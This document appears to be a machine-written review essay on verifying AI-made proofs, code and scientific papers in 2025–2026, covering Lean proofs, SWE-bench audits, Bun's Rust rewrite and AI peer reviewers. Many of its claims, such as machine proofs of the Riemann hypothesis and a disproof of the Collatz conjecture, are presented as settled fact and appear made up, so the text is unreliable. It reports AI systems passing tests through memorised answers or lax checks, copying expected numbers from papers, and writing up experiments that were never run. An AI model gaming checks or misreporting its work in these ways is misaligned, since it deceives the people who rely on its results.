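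The general worry is justified, as the 38 results without their main theorems and Meta's textbooks show. But Euler's formula is an odd example to use against proof checkers. If Euler had tried to prove it in Lean for all solids with flat faces, the proof could not have gone through, because the formula is false for picture frames. He would probably have found the missing condition much sooner. DeMillo and Lipton also predict that checkers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems, because mathematicians keep revising the definitions. But checkers have already accepted proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis.

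In their software regress, a mathematician who accepts a Lean proof must trust the model that wrote it, the translation into Lean, the compiler and the kernel. But the mathematician doesn't have to trust the model, just as a user of Freivalds's test doesn't have to trust whoever supplied the matrix. The compiler and the kernel do need some trust, and the bugs of summer 2026 showed that Lean's kernel could accept a false theorem.

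Some of DeMillo and Lipton's details are also wrong or doubtful. Lean's kernel and nanoda both failed to catch the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture because of different bugs, and an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected it. DeMillo and Lipton instead blame "shared architectural blind spots". OpenAI keeps a public history of changes, and the three papers it withdrew had never been checked in Lean. Yet DeMillo and Lipton say that OpenAI withdrew manuscripts "quietly" and that this exposed a fragile automated pipeline.

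A single false theorem in a shared library could be used to prove anything. However, once developers fix a bug in the proof checker's kernel, anyone can recheck the whole library and find the proofs that no longer pass. Owners of printed tables had no such way to find the errors when six of Vlacq's mistakes spread through twenty sets of logarithms.

Their most serious objection is to ask what use it is to know that a proof exists if nobody can read it. In their view, mathematicians value a proof for ideas they can use elsewhere. If a graduate student can't learn anything from one of OpenAI's manuscripts, they write, its usefulness is "effectively zero".

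Mathematicians can use a proof they don't understand. Many theorems begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and a proof of the hypothesis would let people drop that condition. According to Leech and colleagues, at least one later paper had already built on OpenAI's weaker result about the zeta function. Four other papers in the release also cited it, though this counts for less because the same model wrote them.

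People can also study machine-written proofs and explain them. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The same day, five mathematicians, including Noga Alon and Timothy Gowers, published a short version of the proof that they had checked themselves and connected its main ideas to earlier work.

DeMillo and Lipton are more convincing about experts' attention. They exaggerate when they say that producing a proof now costs nothing. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each of OpenAI's results took between $100 and $1,000 of computing. But that could pay for only a few hours of an expert's time, and there were 722 manuscripts. DeMillo and Lipton propose that a company with an important result send someone to present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, which accepts all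 reasonable abstracts. This would be a good test of whether anyone at the company can explain the proof, but the audience at a short talk could not tell whether a 199-page proof is correct.

### Knowing that a theorem is true without knowing why

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something people can understand and share. They think proof is special because it gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since each person can in principle check it alone. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines, so reading it at one line per second would take more than six months without a break, and might not lead to understanding.

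The mathematician Benjamin Friedman takes a similar position in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls this basically an appeal to authority. He would not say he knows they are true until he had studied them and convinced himself.

By that standard, mathematicians know less than they usually claim to. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to about ten thousand journal pages (Yu and Jia, 2025, *Truth Without Comprehension*), and nearly everyone who uses the theorem relies on other people's word. A Lean proof at least lets a doubter with a large enough computer rerun the check or write a new checker, and the answer does not depend on anyone's reputation.

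De Toffoli and Duede's view can be consistent with Duede's earlier case, made with Davey, for trusting proof checkers, because people can know that a theorem is true without having a proof that explains why. Much of the 2026 debate seems to be about whether mathematicians should care more about the knowledge or the explanation. A September 2026 declaration started by 25 Fields medallists described solving problems as only a tool for gaining understanding.

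Other mathematicians care more about being able to rely on the result. Thomas Hales spent years on Flyspeck even though expert referees were almost certain that his 1998 proof was right. Kontorovich (2025), in *The Shape of Math To Come*, imagines an AI system that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them correct. He would not rely on it, because he would have to read all 100 to find the bad one, and might still miss it. He would gladly use a system that produced only ten papers a year, if each came with a formal proof and he could understand the statements.

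Kontorovich advises the organisation that develops Lean, so he is not neutral, but his reasoning is sound for anyone who wants to build on a result. In his field, analytic number theory, one wrong minus sign can ruin a proof scores of pages long, and someone who understands the proof's main idea can still miss the error.

It is less clear whether people can explain the longest machine-written proofs as the five mathematicians explained the counterexample to Erdős's conjecture. Yu and Jia propose requiring every proof to have at least one simplified version that a person can follow and that stays close enough to the original. They admit that some proofs may have no such version, and that mathematics might then split into parts that people can and cannot understand.

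## Checking code written by AI, 2025 to 2026

Most programs written by AI come with no proof that they are correct. Programmers judge them mainly by running tests, as they have always judged each other's work. Companies that measure how well AI models can program rely on tests even more because they have to grade thousands of attempts automatically. Their records are some of the best evidence of how far a passed test can be trusted.

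### What a passed test is worth

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark (a standard exam for AI models), appeared in 2023. It uses problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects, along with the changes that fixed them. A model gets a report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass if the fix works. The second set already passes on the old code and should still pass, which checks that the fix hasn't broken something else.

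Some of these tests were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers checking each one. It kept 500 for a new version called SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 the best score was 80.9%, and progress had slowed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

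In 49 of the 82 problems, the tests required details missing from the problem description. One problem was to improve a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. The tests had to load a function called `get_annotation`, which the description didn't mention, so a correct fix that used any other name failed before any test ran. In another 26, the tests checked work that wasn't in the description. For example, one description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also required fixes for two others that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.

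If nobody could solve those 82 problems without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best models were already close to that, and some of them had inside knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required an option called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning referred to the project adding an option with this name at about that time.

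OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to check what they had memorized. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could do this when given only a task's identification code. A high score is weak evidence of skill if the model has memorized the answers, just as the agreement between Keach and Robbins was weak evidence of accuracy because the two human computers had copied each other's tables for the *Nautical Almanac*.

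Because the audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, it was good at finding tests so strict that they reject good fixes, but it would have missed most tests that were too lax. Lax tests are the bigger danger for anyone who uses the code, because they let bad fixes through, and models sometimes pass the tests without solving the task.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI later audited this benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious, and five engineers reviewed each flagged task. They judged 249 of them broken, about a third of the public tasks, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

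A score of 80.3% means passing about 587 tasks, but the engineers had found no fault with only 482, so at least 105 of the passes must have been on broken tasks. The models may have guessed what a strict test required, reproduced a memorized answer, or passed because the tests checked too little. In about 69 tasks, the fault the engineers named most often was that the tests checked too little.

### Would the maintainers accept it?

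The maintainers of an open-source project decide which changes to accept. They will have to understand and modify the code later, so they may reject a change even if it passes every test. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports a finding by the research organisation METR that models with high scores on the older benchmarks often wrote changes that maintainers would reject.

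Lu and colleagues work for Cognition, which sells an AI programmer called Devin. Their benchmark, FrontierCode, is meant to measure whether maintainers would accept a code change. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for it, spent over 40 hours on each, and listed the conditions a change would have to meet.

FrontierCode uses ordinary tests along with some less common checks. When a model writes its own tests, the grader runs them on the old, faulty code, where they should fail if they detect the fault. Another check limits which files a model may change and by how much. If a solution uses an unexpected function name, a language model can adapt the tests to fit it, which avoids the `get_annotation` problem. Language models also judge whether the code is readable, so the grade depends partly on the same kind of system that the benchmark tests. To find lax grading conditions, each task's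 author also tried to pass with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution.

One task asked for a single function that would print every warning in a program. For long warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the other lines the old way. Both methods currently send text to the same place, so testing the program's output could not reveal the difference. But if someone later changed the function to save warnings in a file, only the first line of each long warning would be saved. The maintainer would accept only code that used the function properly, so this solution failed.

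A harder version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), followed in October. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. A model's share of acceptable solutions is at least as high as its score, and could be well above it, because a solution scores zero if it breaks a compulsory condition and otherwise gets a mark for quality of up to 100%.

Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models cannot learn the answers in training. This is a sensible precaution after SWE-bench, but it prevents outsiders from auditing the tasks as OpenAI audited the older benchmarks.

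The work on the new version also raised doubts about code written by people. In 80% of the tasks, the model solution differs from the change the project had accepted. Reviewers often found cases that the accepted change did not handle, and one of Cognition's AI agents found a security hole in an accepted change. A maintainer's approval is a useful standard, but it does not guarantee correct code.

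### Using an older program as the answer key

A tester needs some way of knowing the right output for each input, which computer scientists call a *test oracle*. Working out the answers by hand is slow, but if an older program already does the same job, the tester can run both programs on the same inputs and look for differences, a method called *differential testing*. Knight and Leveson used a 28th program in this way to check the other 27, and the method works well when an AI model rewrites a program that people already rely on.

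Cognition quotes such a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0. The model has to write a faster version of the code that decides whether two networks have the same structure in NetworkX, a Python library for studying networks of points and links. The grader runs both versions on many networks, including empty ones and ones with isolated points or different kinds of labels. The new version must give the same answers as the original and run at least 5,000 times faster in a separate speed test.

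Unusual labels matter because Python treats the number 1 and the logical value True as equal. If a user links point 1 to point 2 and then links point True to point 3, NetworkX creates three points, because 1 and True are the same point. A careless rewrite in another language might create four, and a tester who tried only ordinary labels would miss the error.

As with the seismic packages, a disagreement does not show which program is right, so somebody has to look into each case and decide. If the old program has a fault, a new program that copies it will pass and a correct one will fail.

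### Bun's move to Rust

In May 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner used AI to translate all of Bun from the programming language Zig into another language, Rust. Bun, which he had written, is a tool for running JavaScript programs and gets over 22 million downloads a month. In Zig, programmers have to release memory themselves when they no longer need it. Bun sometimes failed to release memory, and occasionally crashed because it released the same memory twice or used memory it had already released. Rust's compiler rejects most code that could cause such crashes.

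*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that Claude translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days, with up to 64 copies working at once. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that the job would have taken three engineers a year. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he had an interest in the project's success, but he published a detailed account of what went wrong.

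Sumner had Claude translate as literally as possible, one file at a time, so that anyone could compare the new code with the old. He also had existing tests written in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, so they worked equally well on both versions. On one Linux system, the set included 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million individual checks. Checking the translation this way is close to differential testing, except that the tests compare the new program with answers somebody had already written down.

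At first, 972 test files failed. Two days later, 23 failed. Sumner adopted the new code on 14 May, after every test had passed on six combinations of operating system and processor and he had confirmed that no tests had been skipped.

One test failed because the new Rust version of Bun improved on the old one. The test gave Bun a file with 25,000 tables nested inside each other, which was supposed to produce an error message. The Rust version needed less memory to process the file, so it read it successfully.

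By July, users and developers had found 19 faults that the translation had introduced, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but worked differently. For example, a Zig programmer can use the function `assert` to perform an action and check its result in one line. One such line added a file to a list. Claude translated it using Rust's `debug_assert!`, which disappears from the released program along with any action inside it. The released version therefore never added the file, and some web pages stopped updating while programmers edited them. The version for developers worked correctly, so testing only that version could not have revealed the fault.

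Another fault appeared only in large projects. Claude had left 64 in the code as a placeholder for a larger value. This reduced the number of long filenames Bun could track from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects had more than that. Tests can easily miss faults of this kind because they usually use small examples in order to run quickly.

Users could also compare the two versions of Bun directly. Prisma, which was preparing to run its customers' programs on Bun, reports running the same script on both. The old version's memory use passed 900 mebibytes after about 96 rounds, while the Rust version's stayed at or below about 118 mebibytes for all 4,096 rounds. The difference came from a fault in the old version.

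Sumner counted 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version had fixed. Comparing that number with the 19 new faults favours the Rust version, because people had used the Zig version for years but had only had a few weeks to find faults in its replacement.

The team looked for more faults by *fuzzing*, in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs and checks whether any cause a crash. After 100 billion runs of the code that reads files, fuzzing had led to about 15 proposed corrections. It doesn't require knowing the correct output for each input, because a crash is a fault whatever the input. But because it checks only for crashes, it can't detect a wrong output that looks normal.

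The first stable version in Rust, *Bun 1.4* (2026), came out on 20 August. Two weeks later, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) fixed 202 issues, and its release notes describe at least 14 of them as features that the previous version had broken. One bug made web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less time out too early. The translation may not have caused all or even most of these problems, because the August release also had many new features, a new way of managing memory and fixes for over 2,900 issues. Combining so many changes made it much harder to judge how reliable the translation was.

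In October, *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) announced 166 more fixes and another translated program, which checks TypeScript code for errors. The program passes all of TypeScript's own conformance tests. This is better evidence than passing tests written by the Bun team, because if the team had misunderstood TypeScript, that would not have affected the expected answers in TypeScript's tests.

### Copies of Claude reviewing Claude

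Bun's tests could not check the translated code until it ran, so Sumner also had copies of Claude review it during the translation. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others looked for mistakes. The reviewers saw the proposed change but not the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume the change was wrong.

One reviewer caught a mistake in new code that had compiled without errors. The code passed a piece of memory to another library, which would release it a moment later, but the code also released it immediately. The library would then have used memory that was no longer available and released it a second time.

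Hiding the writer's reasoning is a good idea, since a reviewer who reads a plausible explanation may accept it without checking. But all the copies had the same training, and probably found the same things difficult. The 19 faults that got through are consistent with this. A line that looks the same in Zig and Rust but works differently could easily seem right to both the writer and a reviewer comparing the two files. Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts such joint failures whenever some cases are harder than others, even if nobody copies anyone else's work. Sumner gives examples of mistakes that the reviewers caught, but no estimate of the share they missed.

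OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro allows a more direct comparison between AI reviewers and people. AI agents investigated the same 286 suspicious tasks as the engineers, and a researcher made the final decisions from the agents' summaries. The researcher judged 200 tasks broken, compared with the engineers' 249. The biggest difference was over tests that checked too little, which were identified in about 30 tasks using the agents' summaries and in about 69 by the engineers. OpenAI describes the agents' process as conservative. This caution is worrying for anyone who relies on AI to review tests, because tests that check too little let wrong code through.

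The engineers had to form their own opinion of each task before they read the AI's analysis, so the analysis was less likely to sway them. But they saw only the tasks that the automatic filter had selected, and nobody reviewed the other 445 in the same depth. If the filter was also poor at noticing missing tests, many more of those 445 tasks may have missing tests.

Using models from different companies should help, as using different methods did for human computers. But these models may not be fully independent. In OpenAI's memory test, models from three rival companies had all learned published fixes from the same benchmark. When a published fix overlooks a case, as many did in Cognition's review, several models could learn the same mistake from it. Compilers of logarithm tables similarly repeated Vlacq's errors because they copied from his tables.

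### How much code can people review?

The Bun translation added 1,009,272 lines. Reading them at one line per second without stopping would take a person 11.7 days, slightly longer than Claude took to write them. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

Sumner read many passages of Zig and Rust side by side, without trying to read everything, and checked that the AI reviewers were catching differences between them. When he noticed a repeated mistake, he changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. For instance, Claude had been writing long comments to justify awkward workarounds, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The problem stopped within a few hours.

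This is an efficient way to deal with mistakes that occur in many files, and probably the only practical one for a change this large. It is much less likely to catch a single mistake, such as the 64 that Claude left in place of a larger number. The referees of Hales's proof had the same difficulty when they checked a sample of its claims.

Since then, the amount of code waiting for review seems to have grown. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen counted more than 5,000 proposed changes still awaiting a decision. In one month, an automated account had made 15,800 changes to the code, compared with 790 by Sumner. Piirainen is a developer who uses Bun, and his frustration with repeated delays to the August release may have made him more critical. The long queue could also mean that the team is careful about what it accepts, but it suggests that AI can propose changes faster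 than the project can decide on them.

Careful review by people takes a lot of work and can still miss flaws. At 40 hours each, FrontierCode's original 150 tasks took at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. In 2024, OpenAI's engineers reviewed SWE-bench for unfair tests, with three of them checking each problem, but they still accepted at least 82 problems that the later audit found to be flawed.

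The later reviewers had an advantage because they started with problems that a capable model kept failing. Someone who reads a test next to the official solution, which passes, may not think of other correct solutions that would fail. A model's failed attempts can supply those examples, so AI can make human review more effective by showing people where to look.

### What a proof could add

Rust's compiler already proves that, in every program it accepts, ordinary Rust code never uses memory after releasing it, whatever the input. Nobody has to read the code or think of a test for this. Programmers can turn off some of the checks in sections marked *unsafe*, as they often must when calling code in other languages. When Sumner wrote about the translation, these sections made up about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust, so anyone looking for memory errors knew where to start.

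The mistake that Claude's reviewer caught was at the boundary between Bun and a library in another language, where the compiler's guarantee ends. Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs at similar boundaries. The compiler also accepted the line with `debug_assert!` because the line handled memory correctly, even though it did the wrong thing.

To rule out mistakes of that kind, someone has to prove that the program gives the right results. AI has made this easier for at least one program, the proof checker con-ron. AI translated both con-ron and Bun into Rust, but only con-ron has a proof that it follows the same method as the original. Con-ron finished checking the Riemann proof less than four months after Joachim Breitner first asked Claude for a checker. The seL4 kernel, a very different job, had taken about 20 person-years, including the work on tools.

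A proof checker is unusually suitable for this because people can state exactly what it should do. Bun has no such specification. Much of its behaviour is meant to match that of Node.js, an older program for running JavaScript. The team measures its progress with Node's own tests, and version 1.4 passed 3,743 test files. To prove that Bun matches Node on every input, somebody would first have to write down exactly what Node does, including behaviour that its developers never intended.

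## Checking AI-generated science without proofs, 2025 to 2026

Most scientific papers make claims about the world, which no proof checker can confirm. Suppose an AI system analyses a clinical trial and writes a paper stating that a drug lowers blood pressure by 8 points. A sceptical reader can check this claim in at least five ways, but most of them test the paper's calculations or reporting rather than whether the drug has that effect.

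| Check | What the checker does | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Finds each cited paper and sees whether it supports the sentence | The account of earlier work |
| Data provenance | Traces the 8 to the file and the run it came from | Whether the paper reports its own results correctly |
| Rerunning the code | Runs the same program on the same data | The calculation |
| Another analysis | Analyses the same data by a different method | The calculation, and whether the conclusion depends on one choice of method |
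| Another experiment | Repeats the trial with new patients | The claim about the world |

If the nurses used a faulty monitor, the paper could pass every check except the last. A successful new trial would still only partly confirm the claim, as Oreskes and colleagues argued about models of the Earth. But repeating experiments can greatly change what people believe. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites large projects that tested results from human scientists and replicated 36% of them in psychology and 61% in experimental economics.

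### References to papers that don't exist

Looking up a reference is the easiest of these checks, yet many authors and reviewers have evidently skipped it. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined every paper published in 2024 and 2025 at three major language technology conferences and found that nearly 300 cited at least one work that does not exist. Half of those came from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025.

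AI systems can avoid inventing references if they look up their sources. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe an audit of 1,814 references in 49 papers written by a 2026 system that checks its own references. The audit found no invented ones. It is harder to tell whether a real paper supports the sentence that cites it, because somebody has to read the paper.

### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

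When an AI agent runs the experiments and writes the paper, people can compare the paper with the files the agent left behind. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) did this for a benchmark in which nine agents each attempted fifteen open research problems. The benchmark's AI judge had found that only 21 of the 135 submissions described the work honestly enough to pass.

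Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. About four in five of the numbers that lacked proper support were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measurement or run. In the blood pressure paper, for example, the 8 might be the result for men only. A program that only searches the files for the number would accept it, and such a test accepted 87–95% of the misattributed numbers.

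Their own checker also compares the words around a number with the labels in the files, and tests whether those words point to that result more clearly than to similar values nearby. It certified 85 numbers, and people could trace 78 of them (92%) to the right source. It certified 23% of the numbers it examined, but people could trace most of the others too, so a number that fails this check needs a closer look but is not necessarily wrong. The benchmark's pass rate is also uncertain, because a different AI judge passed twice as many submissions in a sample of 30.

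Even a paper with correct numbers can overstate its findings. *ScientistCrew* (2026) reports a hand audit of five AI-written papers that found one wrong number out of 618, but five of 179 claims covered more methods or settings than the study had tested. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a worse problem. AI-written papers mentioned extra experiments that were never run, although the writing agent had instructions not to do this. The invented experiments were often in the supporting analysis, where a reviewer is less likely to notice them than in the main results.

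### An expert audit of Kosmos

Kosmos, an AI system from Edison Scientific, spends up to 12 hours analysing a dataset and reading papers before it writes its reports. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, who built the system, had scientists judge 102 statements from three of these reports (*Kosmos*, 2025). The scientists could not see Kosmos's code or the papers it had cited, so they had to do their own analyses and literature searches. Their agreement with a statement is therefore better evidence than if they had only read through Kosmos's work.

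They found 79.4% of the statements accurate. The share was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis and 82.1% for statements about the literature, but only 57.9% for interpretations that combined the two. These percentages imply only 19 interpretations, so the true share for interpretations could plausibly be anywhere from a third to four-fifths. Newer systems may do better.

One Kosmos report drew a conclusion that its data could not support. Kosmos analysed data on chemicals in the brains of cooled mice and got almost the same measurements as the scientists who had collected them. Both Kosmos and the scientists concluded that the brains were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA. Kosmos also concluded that the brains were not making new ones from scratch, but the data recorded only how much of each chemical was present, not how fast the cells were making it.

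### Rerunning code and rebuilding experiments

AI agents have become good at rerunning other people's code. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the original data and code from 54 papers and 221 tasks to complete. Anthropic's Claude Code got 93.4% of the tasks right, and every task right in 78% of the papers. OpenAI's Codex got 62.1% of the tasks right, and every task right in 35.8% of the papers. The researchers had already checked that the code gave the same results three times in a row, so problems in the original code could rarely explain the agents' errors.

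Ten of the tasks were impossible because material was missing, and both agents correctly reported this every time. When the researchers also gave the agents the published papers, Claude Code's score on these tasks fell to 63.3%, because it tended to copy the expected number from the paper. Anyone using an agent to check a result should therefore hide the published answer from it.

Agents do much worse when they have to rebuild the work. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) picked one central result from each of 100 machine-learning papers. The best agent reproduced 41% of the results when the authors had released their code, data and trained model, but only 27% when it had to train the model itself and 12% when it had to write the code. Another agent reproduced 15% when it had to write the code. Salunkhe and colleagues did not test the strongest models, and most failed attempts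 stopped with much of their computing budget unused.

*PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested some of the strongest agents on 93 tasks in fields such as chemistry, optics and robotics. Each task required the agent to rebuild an experiment in specialised simulation software. The graders deleted the agent's results, reran its program from scratch, and marked only the new output. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average mark of 59%, but it fully reproduced only 13 of the 93 experiments. It scored 73% for setting up the models and 69% for running them, but 53% for showing that the results supported the original paper's claim.

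A successful reproduction is good evidence that the authors reported their calculation correctly, but a failure is hard to interpret because the error could be in the agent's work or in the paper. Because these experiments were simulations, even a perfect score would not show that a real antenna, for example, behaves like the simulated one.

Reproducing an AI system's own work also requires its records. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, reports that 83% of them release code but only 38% disclose their random seeds and logs. Without the seed, which fixes a program's random choices, a rerun may give a different answer even if nobody made a mistake.

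Several agents can also analyse the same data, each in its own way. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) reports that in under 1% of such analyses, the agent got its conclusion backwards, for example by reporting that the data supported a hypothesis when the effect went in the opposite direction. An AI auditor with the full record of each analysis did not always notice these errors. The researchers corrected them with a simple program that compared the sign of the effect with the predicted sign.

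### AI reviewers and planted errors

Researchers can measure how well AI reviewers work by planting errors in real papers and counting how many the reviewers find. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 papers, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. The errors ranged from a slightly misquoted value to a citation that reversed the cited paper's conclusion. The best of the 12 AI reviewers found 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics and 81.1% in machine learning.

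How many errors an AI reviewer found depended heavily on how people set it up. Claude Code found 28.8% of the astrophysics errors when given a one-sentence request for a referee report, and 61% when given detailed instructions. It never downloaded the cited papers, though it could have, and it found only 26.7% of the citation errors. Skepthical, a reviewer built by Zubeldia and colleagues that has to read the cited papers, found 46.7% of the citation errors.

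For most systems, fewer than 10% of the comments on the original papers were clearly false alarms. Comments about mathematics were wrong much more often, 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Other AI models judged whether a reviewer had found an error, and a person checked those judgments for only one paper.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, ran a similar test with 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures. Without it, a careful reviewer should ask whether they measured other things and published only what worked, but none of the systems raised this question.

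Litvak did not measure false alarms. The system that found 71 errors made 512 comments on the ten papers, and somebody would have to check them all to learn which were right.

In the trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, human reviewers also missed most of the planted errors, finding between a quarter and a third. The AI reviewers were tested on different papers and errors, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the best of them are already better at finding this kind of mistake. AI reviewers can also catch mistakes that the authors missed. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), an expert credits one with noticing that a paper's numbers were in the wrong order, which made one of them physiologically impossible.

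Neither planted-error trial tested whether AI can judge if an experiment was worth doing or had the right controls. An older trial gives some reason to be cautious about relying on AI for the overall decision. In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) submitted 37 AI-written papers to an automated review, which accepted ten. Human experts then reviewed those ten, and 59% of their reviews reported invented or unsupported claims. The systems that wrote the papers used older models such as GPT-4o.

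### An audit with four human decisions

Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, propose a procedure in which AI does most of the checking and people make the decisions that software cannot. Their main worry is that a tool may give the right answer about the wrong thing, for example if a script tests a different group of patients from the one in the paper. For a claim such as "group B scores higher than group A", the procedure works like this:

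1. **State the claims.** A person writes down the claims and what would count as confirming them. If the result is already published, the check starts from the claims in the paper.
2. **Check them with different tools.** The AI fixes the list of claims, then writes separate scripts in two statistical systems, Python and R. It finishes all the code before running any, so it cannot adjust a setting after seeing a result. If a claim has two readings that could give different answers, it tests both. It then describes in plain words what each script does, and a person reviews the readings it chose.
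3. **Audit the checks.** An auditor, which may be another AI, extracts the claims from the paper again and compares them with the scripts, without seeing the reasoning behind the scripts. It also changes one detail at a time. If a check still passes after a change that should matter, the script was not really using that detail. The auditor lists every mismatch, and a person decides what to do about each one.
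4. **Record who did what.** The AI writes a report showing which decisions came from people and which from the AI. A person then accepts or rejects the final verdicts.

Eigner and colleagues tried the second step on a small mathematical claim, that the largest value of x·e⁻ˣ is 0.37. The exact maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, and the system reported that the claim is false if 0.37 is meant exactly and true if it is rounded. They did not run the audit on this example, and they have not measured how many errors the procedure catches.

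The procedure seems well designed to stop an AI from replacing a claim with an easier one without saying so. But in the current version the same AI writes the scripts for every tool, so it may misread a claim the same way each time. If the Python and R scripts give the same result, the arithmetic is probably right for that data and plan. A person still has to decide whether the plan suits the question, and the procedure does not cover claims that need new data.

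### Rechecking a random sample

Gusev and Bernal Neira propose testing how far people can trust an AI reviewer by having experts recheck a random sample of the claims it has accepted. The experts would publish the error rate and repeat the audit whenever the models change. If the AI does no worse than people on a certain kind of claim, a field could let it judge those claims on its own. If a later audit goes badly, people would resume judging them.

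Suppose the experts recheck 300 randomly chosen claims and find them all correct. If a share p of the accepted claims is wrong, the probability of this happening is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

A reviewer with an error rate of 1% has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, chance of getting through the audit of 300 claims without a mistake, and a reviewer with a higher error rate has a smaller chance. If the experts find no errors, the error rate is therefore below about 1% with 95% confidence. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of claims checked, so getting it down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 claims with no errors. If the experts find one error among the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

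The experts need to check 300 claims whether the AI has accepted ten thousand or ten million. As in Freivalds's test, the checker makes the random choices, so the calculation works even if nobody understands the AI. However, an error rate of 1% would leave 1,000 wrong claims in every 100,000, and the audit does not show which ones.

The calculation also assumes that the experts notice every error in the sample. If they notice only a third, as some human reviewers did in the trials with planted errors, 300 clean results show only that the error rate is below about 3%. If they always overlook a certain kind of error, such as a missing statement about unreported measures, the audit puts no limit on how common that kind is. Reliably rechecking a claim about the world may require a new experiment, and few fields could afford 300 of those.

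### Will checking keep up?

Many scientists already have more ideas than they can test. In September 2026, Codreanu and colleagues published *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech of 637 American and British scientists. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, the survey found that the backlog of untested hypotheses was growing, and that as AI made some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moved to later ones. Of the scientists who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

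Gusev and Bernal Neira think AI reviewers could take over much of this checking. Reviewers built on current models are cheap and can do work that people rarely have time for. One agent tried to reproduce calculations from 111 published physics papers and raised serious concerns about roughly two-fifths of them. AI is also improving quickly. On a benchmark for rerunning published code, no system scored above 21% in 2024, but a model released in late 2025 reached 78%.

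Gusev and Bernal Neira also give an example from their own work, in which AI agents did research in several fields for a few weeks. The agents first reported certified results for 269 of 289 test problems. Other agents then found that the program checking the certificates had accepted invalid steps. Only 188 results survived, though the agents later raised the total to 203. Agents found every error in this research that Gusev and Bernal Neira know of, but no person had independently reviewed all of it, so nobody knows how many errors the agents missed.

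Adding more AI reviewers may help less than their number suggests, because they often make the same mistakes. In one study, a panel of nine AI judges was equivalent to only about two independent votes. People also have limited time to check the output. The agents produced 45 potential papers and eight proposed laboratory programmes. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that spending three days on each would take one person more than seven months, and they consider that too little time per item for a careful check.

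AI reviewers will probably take over most of the checking of citations, numbers and code, which they already do well and are getting better at. But they can't check claims about the world without new observations. Laboratories where robots choose and run experiments may eventually help, but the existing ones are built for narrow tasks. For the eight laboratory programmes, the agents had considered more than 30 directions in catalysis and ranked the most promising, but nobody had yet run any of the experiments.
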